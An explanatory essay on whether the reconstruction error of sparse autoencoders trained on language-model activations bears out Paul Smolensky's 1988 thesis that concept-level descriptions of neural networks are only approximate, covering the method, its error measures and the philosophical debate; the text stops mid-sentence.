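# Does the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders support Smolensky's claim that symbolic descriptions of neural networks are only approximate?

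## What are symbolic descriptions, connectionist networks and sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few features, many of which people can describe in a few words. Researchers have used the method to study large language models since 2023. The features never add up exactly to the original state, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. This error may bear on a much older argument by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he argued that describing a neural network in terms of concepts generally gives only an approximation. His argument was part of a dispute over whether to model the mind with symbols and rules or with networks of simple units.

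### Symbols and units

A symbolic model of a mental task is a program that works on symbols. A symbol, as Smolensky uses the word, refers to something outside the program (a word, an object, a grammatical category), and the program's rules can copy it, compare it or swap it for another.

A symbolic model that puts English verbs into the past tense might hold a list of exceptions ("go" gives "went", "come" gives "came") and a rule, "add -ed to the stem". Given "walk", the program searches the list, finds nothing, applies the rule and returns "walked". Every step can be described using only concepts an English teacher would use, and this description is exact because those steps are the whole model.

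A connectionist network does the same job without a list or a rule. It consists of units, each holding a number, and connections between units, each with a strength, or weight. A receiving unit multiplies each sending unit's number by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that gives zero unless the sum reaches a threshold. The numbers in all the units at a given moment form a vector, the network's pattern of activity. Training consists of showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring its output closer to the right one.

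David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network like this in 1986 to form the past tense of verbs. Its units coded for fine-grained properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", so "go" was a large pattern of activity across many units rather than a single unit. The network learned 460 verbs, most of them regular, in about 200 rounds of training, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry. During training it produced forms like "broked", much as children do, and more training corrected them.

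The trained network produces the correct "-ed" ending for most regular verbs, but no step in its computation applies a rule. Critics pointed out at the time that it did badly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on. "It adds -ed" is therefore a fair summary that is wrong in some cases, and finding out exactly which ones requires examining the numerical computation.

It doesn't follow that every network is like this. The voltages in a digital computer vary continuously, yet it runs symbolic programs reliably. Some connectionists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "implementational", hold that the brain's network implements a symbolic program in the same way. Whether a description in terms of concepts is exact or approximate therefore has to be settled for each network individually.

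### Transformers

Today's language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as alternating between two types. An attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. It closely resembles the older connectionist networks, computing weighted sums and then applying a simple nonlinear function.

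Both types of layer add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it. Each token therefore has a running total, called the residual stream, which is the sum of its starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. (The word "residual" here has nothing to do with the reconstruction error.) After the last layer, the network converts the total into a probability for every token that might come next.

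In this report, "activation" means the vector of numbers at one layer of a network for one token. The vector may come from the residual stream or from inside an MLP layer. Earlier writers often use the word for the number in a single unit.

Training a network reduces its next-token loss. For a single prediction, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that followed. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and zero if it was one. The average loss over a large amount of text measures how well the network predicts.

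An activation is hard to understand one number at a time because single units rarely match single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction almost at right angles to the others. This works tolerably well as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data. For full-sized language models it remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

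There is even less reason to interpret single numbers in the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would change the coordinates without changing the network's behavior.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a definition Smolensky gave in 1990. Under this definition, a network represents a combination by superposition if its vector for "A and B" is the sum of its vectors for A and for B. The paper's example is an image-recognition network whose vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball have a sum close to its vector for a picture of both. Smolensky's definition contains the assumption on which sparse autoencoders depend, that an activation is a sum of meaningful parts, though it doesn't require more features than dimensions.

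### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose each activation is the sum of a few directions from a large stock. To recover these directions, we have to find both the stock and the few members that make up each activation. When there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and we can hope to pick out the right one only by requiring that it use few directions. Solving this problem exactly is computationally infeasible at scale, so a sparse autoencoder approximates the solution with much less computation.

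It begins with an encoder. The encoder takes the activation $x$, subtracts a constant vector $b$, and computes a weighted sum for each entry in the stock, which gives every entry a score. A function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The few that survive are the strengths $z$. The decoder multiplies each surviving strength by the vector that belongs to it, adds up the results and puts the constant back:

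$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are a set of vectors called the dictionary. A feature is one of these vectors together with the sort of text that raises its strength above zero. The width $n$ is the number of vectors in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer with 512 units, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used widths up to 16 million on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

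Sparsity is the number of features in use for one activation. Researchers write it $k$ when they fix it in advance and $L_0$ when they report an average. (A "sparser" autoencoder is one with a lower number.)

Three choices of $\sigma$ are common. Say the scores for four features are −0.4, 0.1, 0.7 and 2.0.

- ReLU replaces negative scores with zero and leaves 0.1, 0.7 and 2.0.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, so that with $k = 1$ only 2.0 is left.
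- JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead (2024)* applied to sparse autoencoders, keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that the autoencoder learns for each feature; with every threshold at 0.5, the survivors are 0.7 and 2.0.

The choice affects training. In every case the autoencoder sees a very large number of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues) and adjusts its weights to make the squared distance between $x$ and $\text{SAE}(x)$ small. A ReLU autoencoder needs an extra push towards short lists, so its training objective has a second term:

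$$\|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

This second term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty grows with the strength of the active features, not just their number, so it pulls every strength below the value that would fit best. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because $k$ already limits the number of active features. JumpReLU autoencoders use a penalty that depends on the number of active features, whatever their strength.

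Neither term of the training objective concerns meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular structure. After training, people or other language models look at the texts that activate a feature and propose a description of it. The training procedure does not guarantee that features will have sensible descriptions, so the fact that so many do is a finding about language models.

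### What the autoencoder leaves out

Any activation splits into two pieces:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \text{error}(x)$$

The error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction, so adding it to the reconstruction from the features recovers the activation exactly. However, nobody has described this error vector in words. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call what the autoencoder fails to explain "dark matter".

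For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder reconstructs it using a single dictionary vector, (1, 1), at strength 3. The reconstruction is (3, 3) and the error is (0, 1). The error's squared length is 1 and the activation's is 9 + 16 = 25, so the error is 4% of the activation by squared length.

In the same example, the error depends on the autoencoder's settings in two ways. A strength of 3.5 would give a reconstruction of (3.5, 3.5) and reduce the squared error to 0.5. An L1 penalty could cause this kind of shortfall in strength. If the autoencoder could also use the vector (0, 1), at strength 1, the error would vanish, because two vectors that point in different directions are enough to build any pair of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that reconstructing real activations also becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, so an error figure means little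 without the sparsity at which it was measured.

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, and it differs from the 4% above in what it divides by. It averages over many activations, and it first subtracts their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the autoencoder did no better than always outputting the mean. Subtracting the mean can change the result a great deal. If the mean activation were (3, 2), its squared distance from (3, 4) would be only 4, so the same error of (0, 1) would count as 25% instead of the 4% we get without the subtraction.

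Even with the mean removed, FVU can make an autoencoder look better than it is. In some models nearly all the variance lies along one direction, which the autoencoder reconstructs almost perfectly, so FVU is low even if the autoencoder reconstructs the other directions poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

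FVU also doesn't measure how the network uses its activations. Later layers might depend heavily on a direction that varies little, or not use one that varies a lot. So researchers also measure the downstream loss. They run the network on ordinary text, replace the true activation at one layer with $\text{SAE}(x)$, run the remaining layers as usual, and record the next-token loss. If this loss is higher than that of the unmodified network, the error contained something the network was using to predict the next token.

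A list of active features is probably the closest anyone has come to describing a language model's state in terms of concepts, and the reconstruction error measures how far the list falls short. Smolensky claimed that the skilled, unreflective processing he hoped to model with networks has no description in concepts that is complete, formal and precise all at once. Is the error what we should expect if Smolensky was right, or would it exist either way?

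## What exactly did Smolensky say was only approximate?

Smolensky's claim that concepts describe the mind only approximately applies to just one part of it, which he called the intuitive processor. This part handles almost everything except consciously following rules, including perception, practiced movement, fluent speech, and an expert's sense of how to attack a problem. He called the part that follows rules the conscious rule interpreter. A beginner in physics uses it to follow a textbook procedure one sentence at a time. Rules like these suit a culture because many people can learn them, check each other's results, and use them with very little experience.

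Most cognitive models of the time assumed that the expert runs the same sort of rules as the beginner, only faster and without noticing. Smolensky wanted to state an alternative clearly, and he said he was not arguing that it was true. He did list the complaints that led connectionists to look for one: programs built on unconscious rules were brittle, common sense was very hard to write down as rules, and the approach had taught researchers almost nothing about the brain. He thought a serious empirical test was probably at least a decade away. In 1988 his claim was therefore a hypothesis with little evidence behind it, and its exact wording matters.

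### The three hypotheses

Under hypothesis (8a), a pattern of activity precisely defines the state of the intuitive processor at any moment. A differential equation governs how the pattern changes, and its parameters, the connection strengths, are the processor's knowledge.

According to hypothesis (8b), a concept that people consciously use, such as "coffee", corresponds to a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky arrived at this by considering a network in which each unit stood for one word and activity spread along links of association. He thought such a network might explain how quickly people name words but could not answer questions or judge grammar. A symbolic program gets its power by performing complicated operations on elements with simple meanings. Units can perform only simple operations, so their meanings have to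 be more complicated.

In hypothesis (8c), Smolensky claims that "complete, formal, and precise" descriptions of the intuitive processor are "generally tractable" only at the level of units (the subconceptual level), not at the level of concepts (the conceptual level). We can call this the approximation thesis, though the label isn't his. A network's equations govern its units, so an analyst has to work out from the units how one pattern affects another. Smolensky expected that the analyst would usually manage this only approximately.

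The source of the difficulty is nonlinearity. Smolensky points out that in a purely linear network, where each unit's value is just a weighted sum of its inputs, the laws for patterns have the same form as the laws for units. If $u$ and $v$ are the patterns for two concepts and $W$ is the matrix of connection strengths, then

$$W(au + bv) = a\,Wu + b\,Wv$$

and anyone who knows what the network does with each concept separately also knows what it does with both. Linear networks can't compute much, however, and the nonlinear step in most interesting ones breaks the equality.

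Suppose a unit becomes active only when its input reaches 1, and the patterns for two concepts each supply 0.6. Neither pattern activates the unit alone, but together they supply 1.2, which does. A description in terms of concepts could include a special rule for this pair. But a hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, any of which might need its own rule.

### Three ways to fall short

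A conceptual description can be any two of complete, formal and precise without contradicting (8c). Three descriptions of the past-tense network each lack one of these properties. "It turns *walk* into *walked*" is formal and exactly right, but it covers only one verb. "It treats a new verb much as it treats verbs that sound similar" covers all the verbs but is too vague to compute with. "It checks a list of exceptions and otherwise adds -ed" is a full procedure, but it gives the wrong output for some verbs. In Smolensky's terms, the first description is incomplete, the second informal and the third imprecise. So the thesis does not imply that every conceptual description must be wrong by some measurable amount.

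His example of an informal description comes from a network with 40 units for features of rooms, such as has-ceiling or contains-toilet. Its connection strengths came from statistics on how people described imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state that includes a coffee cup and no fireplace. It has no unit for "kitchen" or "bathroom", but the combination of features typical of a bathroom fits its connections well, and the same combination without a bathtub fits distinctly worse. We could say that the network has a schema for bathrooms, meaning a set of default expectations about them. Smolensky thought this description helpful, but also thought one might call it "merely metaphorical".

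The word "tractable" makes a large difference to what would count against him. In the same passage he sums up (8a) to (8c) in a stronger sentence, according to which the intuitive processor "does not admit" a complete, formal and precise description in concepts at all. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published the article, printed it with commentaries and a response, and there the difference came to a head. As Smolensky reports their argument, the commentators Dietrich and Fields held that if patterns of activity map consistently onto concepts, an exact conceptual account must exist in principle. He replied that they had ignored the word "tractable". What matters is whether anyone could use such an account to build models, make predictions and give explanations. (He also thought the mapping itself was imprecise.)

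So he was prepared to defend the weaker version. It is more plausible but harder to test, because tractability depends partly on what analysts can do. An exact description with a billion special cases would not refute it.

The thesis is also about processing over time. Smolensky expected the conceptual level to lack exact principles for how patterns interact. Even if someone could translate a network's state at one moment into a complete list of concepts, the thesis would stand unless they could also compute the next state from that list, using rules that mention only concepts. An incomplete list might also be good enough, if later states hardly depended on what it missed.

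### The rival view: mere implementation

Smolensky's hypothesis (10) states the view he most wanted to reject. On this view, valid connectionist models are just a way of running symbolic programs on parallel hardware, and the programs account for behavior exactly and completely at the conceptual level. If (10) is true, then (8c) is false, which he said would be a genuine defeat for the research program.

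In his response to the commentators, Smolensky sharpens the contrast by defining implementation. A lower-level description $\mu$ of a system implements a higher-level description $M$ if the system's higher-level properties are guaranteed to change exactly as $M$ prescribes. A computer with a genuine implementation of Common LISP meets this standard. A programmer can predict what it will do from the LISP program without knowing anything about the circuits.

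Smolensky's claim is consistent with the fact that ordinary computers can simulate connectionist networks. The simulation program manipulates symbols by exact rules, but those symbols stand for the activities of units and the strengths of connections, so the resulting exact description is still a description of units. The same is true of a transformer running on a digital chip.

Smolensky denied only that exact rules for intuitive processing can be stated in the concepts people consciously use for the task. He left out of his comparison symbolic theories like those in linguistics, whose rules use features much finer than any concept a speaker consciously uses. He also conceded that a symbolic theory can do whatever a network can if there is no limit on how fine its elements are or how complex its operations are.

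William Bechtel, a philosopher, suggested in his commentary that (8c) should apply only to the symbolic accounts of the day, since work on networks might lead researchers to revise the concepts themselves. Smolensky called a similar position "revisionist", meaning that a symbolic theory will be complete, formal and precise once connectionism has corrected it. Smolensky knew of no proposal for carrying out the subtler forms of this revision. A learned dictionary of features might count as such a proposal, depending on whether its features are concepts in his sense.

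### How good is each description?

To say how good he expected the approximations to be, Smolensky compared three machines working on the same task: a brain, a parallel computer running a connectionist model of the task, and an ordinary (von Neumann) computer running a symbolic program for it. His statements (13a) to (13d) relate the descriptions of these machines at different levels, and (14) puts the same relations in symbols:

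$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{brain}_{\text{neural}} &= \text{neural model}\\
\text{brain}_{\text{subconceptual}} &\approx \text{connectionist}_{\text{subconceptual}}\\
\text{connectionist}_{\text{conceptual}} &\approx \text{von Neumann}_{\text{conceptual}} \quad \text{(conscious rule application)}\\
\text{connectionist}_{\text{conceptual}} &\sim \text{von Neumann}_{\text{conceptual}} \quad \text{(intuition)}
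\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\approx$ means "equals to a good approximation" and $\sim$ means "equals to a crude approximation". His Table 2 lists how exactly each machine can be described at each level. An earlier version, from Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, has question marks where the brain meets the conceptual level:

| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist model | Symbolic program |
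|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, intuition | ? | rough approximation | exact |
| Conceptual, conscious rule application | ? | good approximation | exact |
| Subconceptual | good approximation | exact | |
| Neural | exact | | |

A symbolic program is exact at the conceptual level because its programmer wrote it in concepts, and a connectionist model is exact at the level of units because it consists only of units and equations. The entries listed as approximate, however, are hypotheses. Smolensky called the good match between brain and model a goal for future research, and said that a rough match would still be consistent with his position.

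The table also shows which level he thought exact prediction required. If a system has an exact description at some level, anyone predicting its high-level behavior can ignore the levels below. That level is the conceptual one for a symbolic program and the level of units for a connectionist model, so how the hardware implements the units doesn't matter.

Smolensky thought symbolic descriptions fit conscious rule following better than intuition. In his sketch, a network that can process language stores each rule ("if this condition holds, do that") as a pattern of activity. When the condition arises, the corresponding part of the pattern becomes active, the memory restores the rest, and the language system carries out the action. The pattern has to remain stable while this happens, and in an earlier paper Smolensky suggested that patterns stable for around 100 milliseconds determine what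 is conscious. The system also follows only one instruction at a time. Such a network resembles a symbolic program fairly closely, so the symbolic description fits. With enough practice, the connections produce the response directly, before the first rule has come to mind, and the symbolic description fits less well. However, Smolensky had no working model of the full process and admitted that no one could yet build one.

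### Coffee, with and without the cup

An example about coffee shows most clearly what a conceptual description misses. In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the symbolic approach, had suggested that one might find the concept of coffee inside a connectionist state by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky tried this with a handful of imagined units.

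| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid contacting porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference represents coffee as found in a cup. One could equally well subtract "can without coffee" from "can with coffee", or do the same with a tree or a man, and each subtraction would give a different pattern. Smolensky compares the results to members of a family, which resemble one another without all sharing a single set of features. In a symbolic program, a symbol's context is the other symbols around it, while in a network, he says, the context is inside the symbol.

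Adding the difference back to the pattern for the empty cup restores the original pattern exactly. The approximation arises when we want a single pattern for coffee that works in every context. That pattern would have to leave out "brown liquid contacting porcelain", because coffee in a can doesn't touch porcelain. If we then added it to the pattern for a cup, the sum would match "cup with coffee" except for that missing feature, which describes the contact between the coffee and the cup.

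This leftover is the closest thing in the article to a reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder also has to use the same vectors in every context, but it could give an interaction like this one its own vector.

Smolensky admitted that the example is crude, and that real units would stand for something less familiar than hot liquid. He still thought the concept of coffee was useful despite the differences between coffee patterns, because what they share leads the network to treat coffee in similar ways wherever it appears. In his view, this rough similarity plays nearly the same role as the symbol "coffee" being identical each time a program uses it.

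### Newton's laws and a network for circuits

Smolensky's favorite comparison was with physics. He thought that symbolic models relate to connectionist models much as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes large, slow objects extremely well, and quantum mechanics explains why it works and where it fails. But the world does not follow classical mechanics the way a computer follows a program. A procedure that assumed every quantity has a definite value would go wrong at small scales.

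A network that Smolensky built with Riley in 1984 illustrates what he meant. It answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change when a particular resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. A second group, the "knowledge atoms", represents the combinations of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Under Ohm's law, for instance, voltage equals current times resistance, so voltage must rise if resistance rises while current stays the same, and an atom can represent that combination. The law itself is spread over the many atoms whose combinations obey it, rather than contained in any single unit.

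A question fixes the values of some units, and the others then change their values hundreds of times. Each change is partly random, and the randomness shrinks to zero as the computation proceeds. A quantity called harmony measures how well the network's overall state fits its connections, and the network tends toward states of high harmony. The states that obey all the circuit laws have the highest harmony.

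Described in concepts, this network looks much like a rule follower. At certain points, part of the network settles on part of the answer, in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that reasons forward from the given facts. If the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it is mathematically guaranteed to reach the correct answer, so Ohm's law predicts its answer exactly.

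The network is more likely to give a wrong answer when it has less time. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, whereas a strict logical system could deduce anything from a contradiction. If the question contains too little information, the network settles on one of the answers that remain possible. Ohm's law can't predict these results because the network satisfies a large number of weak constraints rather than applying the law, though the outcome matches the law in the ideal case.

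The example qualifies the approximation thesis considerably. Even for intuitive processing, a description in concepts can be exact about the final answers in a well-defined range of cases, but it gets the process that leads to them wrong, as well as the answers outside that range. Smolensky identified the two descriptions with the linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what a speaker does). In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a 1987 draft of his commentary, the computer scientist McCarthy wrote that they looked to him more like two levels of description of performance.

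Smolensky's circuit network also did not learn what it knew, because its designers built their own knowledge into it. Alan Prince and Steven Pinker pressed this point against connectionist models in general, in their commentary on Smolensky's article. When researchers wire a network by hand to behave properly, the higher-level theory explains why it has those connections, so it seems odd to call that theory the approximate one. One could go further and say that it would be a miracle for a network to match a symbolic program even roughly, unless someone had designed it to. Researchers could answer that objection with a network that learned its connections from examples, but not with the circuit network.

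In his response, Smolensky also described when the approximation should be good. Physicists recover classical mechanics from the deeper theory by taking limits, roughly by letting masses become very large and speeds very small. He proposed that symbolic descriptions of networks also become accurate in limits, as the number of units, the strength of the connections, or the time for settling or learning goes to infinity, or as the overlap between stored patterns goes to zero.

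Suppose a network stores two patterns as vectors of length 1 whose inner product is 0.1, and we measure the strength of the first by taking its inner product with the current state. If the first is present at strength 1 and the second at strength 2, we get 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 1. With no overlap, we would get 1. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular vectors as it has dimensions, so if language models do store more features than they have dimensions, they can't reach the limit of no overlap.

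### Is an approximate theory a false one?

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, one of the published commentaries, the philosopher Stich argued that if Smolensky was right, the consequences would be more radical than Smolensky had let on. Stich compared symbolic theories to the caloric theory of heat. In the late eighteenth century, Lavoisier explained heat as an elastic fluid, caloric, that permeates bodies, and the theory supported decades of increasingly accurate predictions. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, then did better over a wider range of cases, and physicists concluded that the caloric theory was false and that caloric does not exist. Stich saw no reason to judge symbolic theories differently if they turn out to be approximations that hold only in limited domains.

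Stich knew that a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that they don't exist. So Stich needed a reason to think that mental symbols are more like caloric, which doesn't exist, than like planets. His reason was that symbols in the traditional models are discrete items that a program can add, remove or move around. One can give such a program the concept of an echidna by adding a symbol for echidnas, but giving it to a connectionist network means adjusting weights all over the network, which typically leaves no identifiable cluster of elements that refers to echidnas. He granted that his conclusion was a judgment call.

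Smolensky conceded that, in a strictly literal sense, the higher-level theory is wrong if the lower-level one is right. But he thought Stich had drawn a strange lesson from the history of heat. Scientists abandoned the idea of caloric but kept thermodynamics, and the kinetic theory explained why its laws hold. Similarly, Smolensky expected symbols to lose the hard, stable existence that traditional theories gave them but survive as more abstract things that emerge from the activity of units.

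Smolensky based this answer on what he called the Principle of Approximate Explanation. If a lower-level theory implies that the laws of a higher-level theory hold approximately in certain circumstances, then the higher-level theory can explain what happens in those circumstances. For most events, it will offer the only explanation anyone can give in practice.

Defenders of a later position, moderate eliminative connectionism, replied that Smolensky had already granted most of what Stich wanted. In their view, he is committed to saying that symbolic theories are false and that the things they posit do not exist. Unlike him, they predicted that cognitive science will gradually replace symbolic theories with higher-level theories of some other kind, and they denied that his principle gives him any special advantage on that question. They seem right about the principle, since it protects any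 higher-level theory that follows approximately from the lower one, whether or not that theory is about symbols. Whether the best higher-level theory will be symbolic depends on what researchers find inside networks.

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine suspected that by "approximately true" Smolensky could mean only that symbolic theories get the inputs and outputs about right, in which case the theories' explanations of behavior are "fantasy". If the structure these theories describe did constrain how the network works, the network would be implementing a symbolic program. A theory might also be approximately true because it describes an ideal system that real hardware realizes with occasional faults, or because it correctly describes one part of a larger system, but Smolensky did not have either sense in mind.

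Smolensky replied that they had overlooked the coffee patterns. These are never exactly the same, so no exact rule about coffee applies to them, but their similarity is part of why the network behaves as it does. That seems enough to show that the middle position is coherent, though not that it is true of any particular network. To show that, one would have to find the patterns in a trained network and check that its behavior depends on what they have in common.

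McCarthy thought that Stich's argument proved too little. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), written after he had read the exchange, he imagined an ordinary computer running LISP with a holographic memory, in which every item is spread over the whole medium and no instruction or piece of data has a localized structure. Programs can still address the memory in the ordinary way, so the machine is still a LISP machine and its symbols are no less real. The example also shows that concepts can be spread over many units, as in Smolensky's (8b), while an exact symbolic description remains available, contrary to his (8c). Evidence that a network's representations are distributed is therefore not by itself evidence that symbolic descriptions of it are only approximate.

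His other main complaint was that connectionist models lacked what he called elaboration tolerance, the capacity to take in new kinds of facts without being rebuilt. The network for rooms has inputs only for the contents of one room, so it can't represent that the butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Smolensky accepted the criticism, but blamed the immaturity of the field and pointed to work on representing relations. The complaint was about what networks of the time could do, so it leaves open how precisely concepts could describe a more capable network.

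McCarthy's doubt that a complete theory exists even at the lower level is more directly relevant. He compared such a theory to the specification of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, and called that specification incomplete. Smolensky had already explained that by completeness he meant only that the lower-level theory applies in principle to everything the system does, not that it gives the best explanation of everything. McCarthy's doubt is fair when applied to theories of the brain, but it has much less force against a trained transformer, because the weights and the equations that use them determine the probabilities it gives for every possible input.

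## Are sparse autoencoder features the symbols his claim is about?

The approximation thesis is about descriptions in terms of concepts, so the reconstruction error is relevant to it only if a list of active features is such a description. Features may instead be closer to what Smolensky called subsymbols. A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit, which represents something more fine-grained than a concept and takes part only in numerical computation.

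Sparse autoencoder features fall between symbols and subsymbols. Each dictionary vector is a pattern over many units, which is what hypothesis (8b) says a concept should be. But each feature also has a strength, and the network's later layers compute with numbers rather than moving symbols around. The form of features and the way they interact therefore don't show whether they are symbols, so we also have to ask what they mean.

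### Concepts, subsymbols or both

Suppose first that features are concepts. The reconstruction error would then measure how imprecisely a list of concepts describes one state of the network. An error that no autoencoder could remove is roughly what we would expect if Smolensky's claim were true. An error of zero would count against the claim but wouldn't refute it, because Smolensky also doubted that exact rules govern how concepts interact.

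Features could instead be subsymbols. Smolensky gives this reading some support in a passage that asks how researchers should find out what the elements below the level of concepts represent. Modelers of the time usually borrowed fine-grained features from an existing theory, as Rumelhart and McClelland did from phonetics. He suggested that they could also train a network, let it develop its own internal representations, and analyze those. Researchers now do roughly this with sparse autoencoders.

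If features are subsymbols, the error shows only that a new vocabulary below the level of concepts is incomplete. The network can still be described exactly in terms of its units, and we have learned little about concepts. In the coffee example, the rows of the table are fine-grained features and the concept is the pattern they form. Even if a dictionary captured every row perfectly, we would not know whether any single pattern for coffee works in all contexts.

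The remaining possibility is that some features are concepts and others are not. Let $C$ be the set of features that match concepts, $F$ the set of finer or stranger ones, and $d_i$ the dictionary vector of feature $i$. Then

$$x = \Big(b + \sum_{i \in C} z_i d_i\Big) + \sum_{i \in F} z_i d_i + \text{error}(x)$$

Only the part in large brackets describes the activation in concepts, so the conceptual description leaves out the sum of the last two terms. Suppose the activation is (4, 3, 1) and $b$ is zero. A feature for coffee contributes (4, 0, 0), and a feature that matches no concept contributes (0, 3, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 1), about 4% of the activation by squared length, but the conceptual description leaves out (0, 3, 1), about 38%. The reconstruction error can therefore be small even when the conceptual description is poor.

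### How fine are real features?

Some features look like ordinary concepts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers at Anthropic found for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the feature's strength, the language model kept bringing up the bridge. Someone writing about San Francisco might well have the same concept in mind.

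Other features draw finer distinctions than a reader would think to make. With a dictionary of 512 vectors, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few other characters. With 4,096 vectors, they found three. One responded mainly to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which few people could recognize by eye.

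Grammar is a harder case. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) describes studying how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. (Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in his own name.) Several features seemed to carry information to later parts of the network about whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the texts from the whole dataset that activated these features most strongly, many of the features seemed to have a more specific role. He concluded that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary with context.

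A feature with a clear name may not be a concept in Smolensky's sense. Grammatical number, for example, has a name, but fluent speakers rarely think about it as they talk. Smolensky classed much of linguistics as subsymbolic for reasons like this.

This limits what automated interpretability scores can show. To compute one, researchers give a language model texts in which a feature is active and have it describe the feature. The model then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will respond to new text, and the researchers compare these predictions with the true strengths. When Bricken and colleagues did this, features scored better than single units. Human ratings were also higher for features, with a median of 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for units.

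High scores count against the idea that features are mostly meaningless. But we can't use them to determine whether features are concepts or subsymbols, because both can have accurate descriptions. For instance, the phonetic features in the past-tense network were below the conceptual level, but a phonetician could use a description of each one to predict exactly when it was present.

Describing features in words also loses information that the reconstruction error doesn't measure. The autoencoder computes its reconstruction from each feature's exact strength, while a phrase like "Golden Gate Bridge" conveys at most that the feature is active. In the earlier example, the activation was (3, 4) and the autoencoder used the vector (1, 1) at strength 3, for a squared error of 1. If we know only that the feature is active and assume a typical strength of 2, the reconstruction is (2, 2) and the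 squared error rises to 5. So even if every feature is a concept, the reconstruction error understates how imprecise a purely verbal description would be.

It's also unclear how large a concept is. Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds, or for both. In his example of colored shapes, a network represents three colors and three shapes with six vectors, and represents a red triangle by adding the vectors for red and triangle. A wide enough autoencoder could instead learn nine vectors, one for each combination. Both sets of vectors reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the larger set uses one feature at a time instead of two, so training for sparsity tends to favor it. An autoencoder can therefore have a low error without having found the elements the network itself uses.

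The mixed reading fits these examples best. If it is right, testing Smolensky's claim with the error requires knowing how much of each reconstruction comes from features that are concepts in his sense. Interpretability scores measure how well people or language models can describe a feature, not whether anyone uses it in their thinking, so they can't tell us that amount.

### Does everything in an activation have to be a feature?

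The first reading also needs an assumption about how much of a network features can cover. The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual loose form, is that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. Smith points out that this could mean two quite different things:

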